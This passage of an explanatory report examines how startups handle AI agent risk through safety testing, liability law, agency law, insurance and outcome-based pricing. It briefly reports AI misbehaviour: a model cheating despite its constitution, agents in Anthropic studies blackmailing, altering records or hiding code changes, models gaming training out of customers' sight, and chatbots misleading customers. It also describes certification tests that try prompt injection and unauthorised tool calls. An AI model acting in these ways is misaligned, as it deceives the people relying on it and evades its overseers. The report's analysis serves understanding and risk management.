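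A startup that runs the model itself also loses the protection on the developer's servers. The model keeps whatever safety training it received, but the startup has to supply its own classifiers and monitoring, as Uber did with its filter. Further training could weaken the original safety training, so the startup would have to test for that after every change. The small open model that learned to cheat despite its constitution shows that full access does not guarantee better behaviour.

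### Research problems in commercial form

Startups face practical versions of problems that alignment researchers have studied for years. The table compares four of them with what companies usually do.

| Research problem | Common practice in products | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying goals | Written policies, scripts and spending limits | A way to convey limits that nobody wrote down |
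| Supervising hard-to-check work | Human approval, expert review and model judges | Reviewers who stay alert and are not misled by a confident report |
| Robustness | Filters, test conversations and restricted access | Assurance about new attacks, unfamiliar cases and the next model |
| Monitoring | Logs, alerts and checks before a tool call runs | Full reasoning, internal evidence and a known rate of missed problems |

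People disagree about whether commercial work on these problems advances alignment research. One argument in favour is that products expose failures nobody would have thought to test for. OpenAI writes that some edge cases appear only at scale, and it revises the Model Spec partly in response to public complaints. Concrete failures are also easier to study than hypothetical ones. In case studies that followed its blackmail research, Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a code change or coached a person acting for them. It argues that such examples let developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

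The opposing view is that companies fix what customers notice. Redwood Research's author expects visible kinds of exaggeration to improve fairly quickly, because they make products less useful, but doubts that commercial pressure alone will fix the kinds that are hard to measure. The author worries more that a developer who keeps whichever training method produces the best-behaved product may end up with models that look like a success but still game their training where customers can't see it.

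Anthropic's experiments give some support to this concern. Training on near-copies of the blackmail test lowered misconduct on that test but did not improve results on separate measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting around a refusal. They warn that when the fault is a sign of a broader problem, direct training can fix the symptom and make the problem harder to detect.

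The advice examples did improve behaviour in situations they were not written for, so commercial pressure and deeper research can produce the same fix. Startups could check whether their own repairs also work in new situations. After rewording a refund policy to close the lamp loophole, a startup could test the new wording on loopholes its engineers had not seen when they wrote it. If the agent failed those tests, the rewording would have closed only the lamp loophole.

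## Liability, insurance and pricing

When an agent makes a mistake, the cost falls on the business that uses it, the startup that sold it, an insurer or the person it misled. One of the first rulings on who should pay involved a chatbot and an air fare.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied six days after the first purchase, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference. One of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading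 words".

Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on its website, and that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the second argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

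Rivers found that Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care to keep its statements accurate and had not taken it. The airline could not explain why a customer should trust one part of its site more than another. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each, and the ticket prices it lists give damages of C$670.88.

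The ruling carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. Mondaq notes that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000 and that higher courts do not have to follow the ruling. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), a lawyer, considered it an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it is also unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all, although later accounts routinely describe it as an AI that invented a discount.

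Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy of them. A company that submitted a clear disclaimer might do better, but it would still struggle to argue that its support bot is a separate legal entity. A customer who lost money by relying on the login policy that Cursor's support bot invented could have made much the same claim as Moffatt.

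### Disputes over agents that act

The airline's chatbot only gave information, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser can shop for its user. In March 2026 a court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's use of Comet to shop on Amazon while concealing that an agent was involved. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, report that the case rests on an American law against computer misuse. The order was provisional and concerned access to Amazon's site, so it doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

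Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is making a much larger claim, also over AI-generated text. It is seeking at least $110 million from Google because Google's AI search summaries described a lawsuit by the state attorney general that did not exist. The company says this cost it $25 million in sales in 2024, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

Many losses probably never reach a court. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner who honoured the wrong prices that AI tools had quoted to customers. Railway's recovery of the PocketOS data presumably reduced what Crane could claim.

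### What agency law adds to alignment

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, fills gaps in instructions. It also covers loyalty and the interests of outsiders, which Riedl and Desai think AI developers have neglected.

Under the duty of loyalty, all the benefit of an agent's work belongs to the principal, the person it represents. If a business sends someone to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and he finds them for $9,000, he may not keep the extra $1,000. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a shopping agent could meet all three standards while steering its user towards a seller that pays the agent's owner. Desai and Riedl cite an AI shopping service that takes a 20% commission on sales. They want developers to add loyalty to their training goals, within the limits of the law.

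The law also protects the outsider who deals with an agent. Suppose the homeware shop tells the kettle's manufacturer that its agent handles all claims. The shop has privately told the agent to accept no less than $25, but the agent settles for $15. If the agent were an employee, the manufacturer could probably hold the shop to the deal, because the shop had made the employee look authorised. This rule, called apparent authority, gives the shop a reason to enforce its limits, since it can't undo a bad deal by revealing a private instruction.

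The shop could then recover the missing $10 from an employee who had exceeded his authority. With a software agent, it would have to seek the money from the startup, and the contract between them would determine what the startup owed.

Outsiders also need to know whom they are dealing with. Riedl and Desai give the example of a bot that books restaurant tables and resells them. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has no customer to pursue. They recommend training agents to disclose that they are agents and whom they represent. Disclosure has a drawback for users, because a site that can recognise agents can also exclude them. Amazon, for example, has a commercial reason to exclude rival shopping agents because it has its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

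Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms that developers should design against, through both training and ordinary technical controls such as login requirements. They oppose courts treating software as a legal agent, partly because it cannot consent to the relationship. They also fear that the more independence the law attributes to AI agents, the more companies will use them to limit their own liability, as Air Canada tried to do.

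Careful design may also help a company in court. Riedl and Desai describe how eBay spent almost $20 million a year on a system for policing counterfeit goods, which helped it defeat a trademark lawsuit by the jeweller Tiffany. A startup with good test records might likewise find it easier to show that it had taken reasonable care. But this is an inference from trademark law, and no court in these cases has examined how anyone tested an agent.

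### Dividing a $200,000 loss

Suppose the shop's refund agent moves to a new model and begins to misread the final-sale rule. Over several weeks it refunds 2,500 purchases that did not qualify, at an average of $80 each, which costs the shop $200,000. Every payment is under the $100 limit, so none goes to staff.

Two contracts matter here, one between the shop and the startup and one between the startup and the model developer. Desai and Riedl expect the terms for agents to resemble those for existing software, which disclaim any promise that the product will work perfectly. Business software contracts also commonly cap damages at the fees paid over the previous year.

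Suppose the shop pays the startup $2,000 a month, the cap is one year's fees ($24,000), and the model developer accepts no liability for wrong outputs. The table shows who pays if the startup is at fault, with and without a professional liability policy that has a $10,000 deductible.

| Arrangement | Shop pays | Startup pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $24,000, no insurance | $176,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
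| Cap of $24,000, startup insured | $176,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| Cap of $1 million, startup insured | $0 | $10,000 | $190,000 |
| Cap of $1 million, policy excludes AI | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |

In the second row, the startup's insurance doesn't help the shop, because a liability policy pays only what the startup legally owes. A buyer who wants protection therefore has to negotiate a higher liability cap as well as ask for proof of insurance. In the last row, the startup has promised more than it can probably afford, and if it goes bankrupt, the shop still bears most of the loss.

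The insurer's share also depends on how the policy counts losses. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, warn that it could be hard to decide whether repeated errors by an AI tool count as one loss or several. If the 2,500 refunds count as one loss, the insurer pays everything above the $10,000 deductible. If they count as 2,500 losses of $80, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

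Neither cap binds the shop's own customers, because they never signed these contracts. A customer in Moffatt's position can claim from the shop, which then has to recover what it can from the startup. The insurer Chubb warns businesses that others may hold them responsible for an AI system they authorised, even where its vendor contributed to the failure.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Older policies seldom mention AI, so whether they cover an agent's mistake is often open to interpretation. Insurers call this "silent" cover. More than 90% of their AI exposure is silent and largely unpriced, according to research summarised in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for agents, produced the research with people from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some in the industry called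 its warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from standard corporate policies, aicentral reports. WR Berkley's exclusion would cover "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could include a product that merely contains AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusion immediately.

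Verisk, which writes standard wording for most American commercial insurers, has published two forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One excludes claims for bodily injury and for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The other excludes only personal and advertising injury. These forms would matter to a company in Google's position but would have little effect on the $200,000 of bad refunds, because a purely financial loss normally falls under professional liability. Some insurers now attach "absolute" AI exclusions to standard policies, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), and Francis-Pike and colleagues describe the same trend in professional cover.

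Specialist insurers sell policies to fill the gap. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of cover, including for an agent's incorrect decisions, improper tool use and failures to pass a case to a person. It tests models before agreeing to insure them, and Newsmax reports that it declines anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health.

### AIUC-1

AIUC came out of stealth in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, among them Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). By September 2026 it had raised $40 million, reports Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Certification works roughly like this:

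1. The startup decides which agent to certify, including which tools and data the audit covers.
2. It chooses an accredited auditor, such as Schellman or BSI, which collects evidence about its policies and controls.
3. AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks and difficult conversations. These try to inject instructions, make the agent invent information or get it to call tools without authority.
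4. The auditor writes a report and AIUC issues the certificate. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit takes place once a year.
5. Insurers use the results to decide whether to cover the agent and at what price. AIUC's launch statement, in Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025), ties both cost and availability to the audit.

Other requirements concern what happens after a failure. For example, CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a written plan for responding to outputs that seriously harm customers, with a named person responsible for the plan.

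ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents and was by then worth $11 billion, was the first company to buy a policy on this basis. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced that customers could now insure their agents' actions "just like any other employee". This overstates the similarity. Newsmax mentions a property firm that tried to insure its agent as a regular employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

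ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but its announcement gives no failure rate, premium, coverage limit or list of exclusions. The company also says that one customer certified an agent for property enquiries in four weeks, with help from ElevenLabs' engineers.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser sees several weaknesses in the certification. The standard does not define "AI agent", so a startup could certify its safest product and let buyers assume that the certificate covers the rest. Auditors compete for repeat business from the companies they audit. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies whose clients paid for their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

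AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they lose money when a certified agent fails. This does distinguish AIUC from rating agencies, which did not pay when a bond defaulted. But the incentive weakens as other companies carry more of the risk, and according to AIUC's announcement, "leading insurers" offer the policy.

### Can a premium reflect the risk?

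Neely argues that pricing an agent's failures will discipline companies faster than any framework document. This should work if companies pay noticeably lower premiums for safer agents, which requires insurers to know which agents are safer.

Suppose an insurer covers 300 agents for a year and receives no large claims. The chance of a large claim could still be as high as about 1% a year for each agent, because the upper limit after n trials with no events is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. If a typical large claim is $200,000, the average yearly cost per agent would be $2,000 at a 1% chance but $200 at 0.1%. The insurer therefore has no good way to tell whether a $2,000 premium is fair or ten times too high.

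If every agent switches to a new model each quarter, the insurer has only 75 years' worth of experience with each model, and the upper limit rises to about 4%.

AIUC's tests provide evidence before any claims are made, but they are deliberately hostile, so an insurer can't treat them as a random sample of an agent's future conversations. If it could, passing all 5,835 would probably mean a failure rate below about 0.05%. To set a premium from the actual results, the insurer would have to estimate how often real attacks occur and what each would cost. With quarterly retests, an agent could also run for up to three months on a model that nobody has tested for the certificate.

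An insurer can estimate how much damage an agent is able to do more confidently than it can predict the agent's behaviour. A refund tool that pays at most $100 per order and $5,000 a day limits the loss whichever model uses it, even after an upgrade. Premiums based on permissions, spending caps and backups could therefore be fairly accurate. Startups would also pay less if they had the controls that would have done most to prevent the database deletions.

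Caps on single agents do not protect an insurer from a fault that many agents share. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 startups, each with a 1% chance of a $200,000 loss in any year. It will pay an average of $2 million a year. If the losses are independent, its annual payout will exceed $4 million less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 startups rent the same model and one fault affects them all, the average is the same, but the insurer will pay $200 million in one year out of a hundred.

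Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, aicentral reports. He was concerned about a failure in a widely used model that would produce thousands of claims at once. AIUC also acknowledges the risks of dependence on shared suppliers and correlated behaviour in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. A startup can do little about this risk, and good results on its own tests would not lower it.

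### Paying for each resolved conversation

Pricing can also shift risk from the buyer to the startup. Intercom and Sierra both charge for their agents' results, such as a resolved conversation, so a business doesn't pay for attempts that visibly fail. The arrangement depends on what counts as resolved. A contract can count only conversations where the customer confirms that her problem is solved, or it can also count those where she stops replying.

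Suppose the homeware shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations. It solves 600 problems, 150 customers give up, and 250 reach staff. The shop pays $1 for each resolution and $6 in wages for each conversation staff handle. The contract counts a conversation as resolved if the customer neither asks for a person nor writes again within three days. The second column shows what happens if the startup makes the option to reach a person harder to find and 50 more customers give up.

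| | At first | Staff harder to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved by the agent | 600 | 600 |
| Customers who give up | 150 | 200 |
| Reported resolution rate | 75% | 80% |
| Startup's revenue | $750 | $800 |
| Shop's total cost | $2,250 | $2,000 |

The startup earns more and reports a better resolution rate, although its agent solves no more problems than before. The shop's bill also falls, so the shop may not object until the customers who gave up stop buying from it. This is reward hacking by a business, with that rate as the flawed measure, and it can happen without any model misbehaving.

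Counting only confirmed resolutions creates the opposite error, because satisfied customers often leave without replying. If 240 of the 600 confirmed, the startup would need to charge about $3.13 per confirmed resolution to earn the same $750. Its agent might also start pestering people for confirmation.

Vendors can fairly argue that other pricing models create worse incentives. A fee per message rewards long conversations, and a fee per user gives the seller no direct reason to solve customers' problems. A business that discovers an inflated rate can also leave when its contract ends. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists weak escalation among the common risks of customer-service agents, so someone should at least have examined how a certified agent passes people to staff.

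A shop can check for itself by contacting a random 100 of the 750 customers whose conversations counted as resolved. In this example, about 20 would say they still had the problem, and the shop could then negotiate a discount or a stricter definition of "resolved". It should also count people who complain later by telephone, since the startup's software may record only the chat.

### Pressure on safety work

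Buyers' reviews push startups to test more. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani says legal liabilities have held back wider use of AI at larger companies, and Zeltser thinks buyer demand is the clearest reason to seek certification. Desai and Riedl say well-behaved models have become a selling point for established developers, who have reputations to protect.

Companies also appear to be under pressure to make the tests quick. ElevenLabs advertises certification in weeks and says agents built on its platform start up to 75% of the way to certification. Klaimee, a rival insurer, asks 30 questions, runs more than 100 probes and promises an answer within 24 hours. An agent that passed 100 representative tests could still fail about 3% of the time. Zeltser has seen the same competition over speed in older security audits, where promises of a "fast and easy" process threatened the credibility of the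 certificates.

Thorough testing is expensive mainly because startups have to repeat it. To show that its agent fails in fewer than 0.1% of conversations, a startup must run about 3,000 representative tests without a failure. At $0.50 each, the tests cost $1,500. A startup with 20 business customers, each with its own policy, would spend $120,000 a year if it reran the tests for every customer at each of four model changes. It would also need people to examine the results.

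Sales deadlines plausibly lead startups to launch before they finish such work, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. For example, Brave found flaws in Comet after its launch, but this doesn't show that Perplexity was in a hurry, since auditors can miss flaws even when they aren't rushed.

The effect of rivals who give their agents more freedom is also an inference, but the incentive can be calculated. Suppose one refund agent handles 70% of 1,000 monthly requests without staff, and a rival startup's less restricted agent handles 90%. If each request handled by staff costs $6, the rival's agent saves the shop another $14,400 a year. But if the extra freedom also raises the yearly chance of a $200,000 loss by ten percentage points, and the startup's liability is capped at $24,000, the shop's expected loss rises by $17,600 a year. This is more than the saving, so the shop would be better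 off with the restricted agent. The rival startup's expected loss rises by only $2,400 a year, and it gains a customer worth $24,000 a year. The shop will see the saving in the first month, but it has no reliable way to find out whether the added risk is ten percentage points or one.
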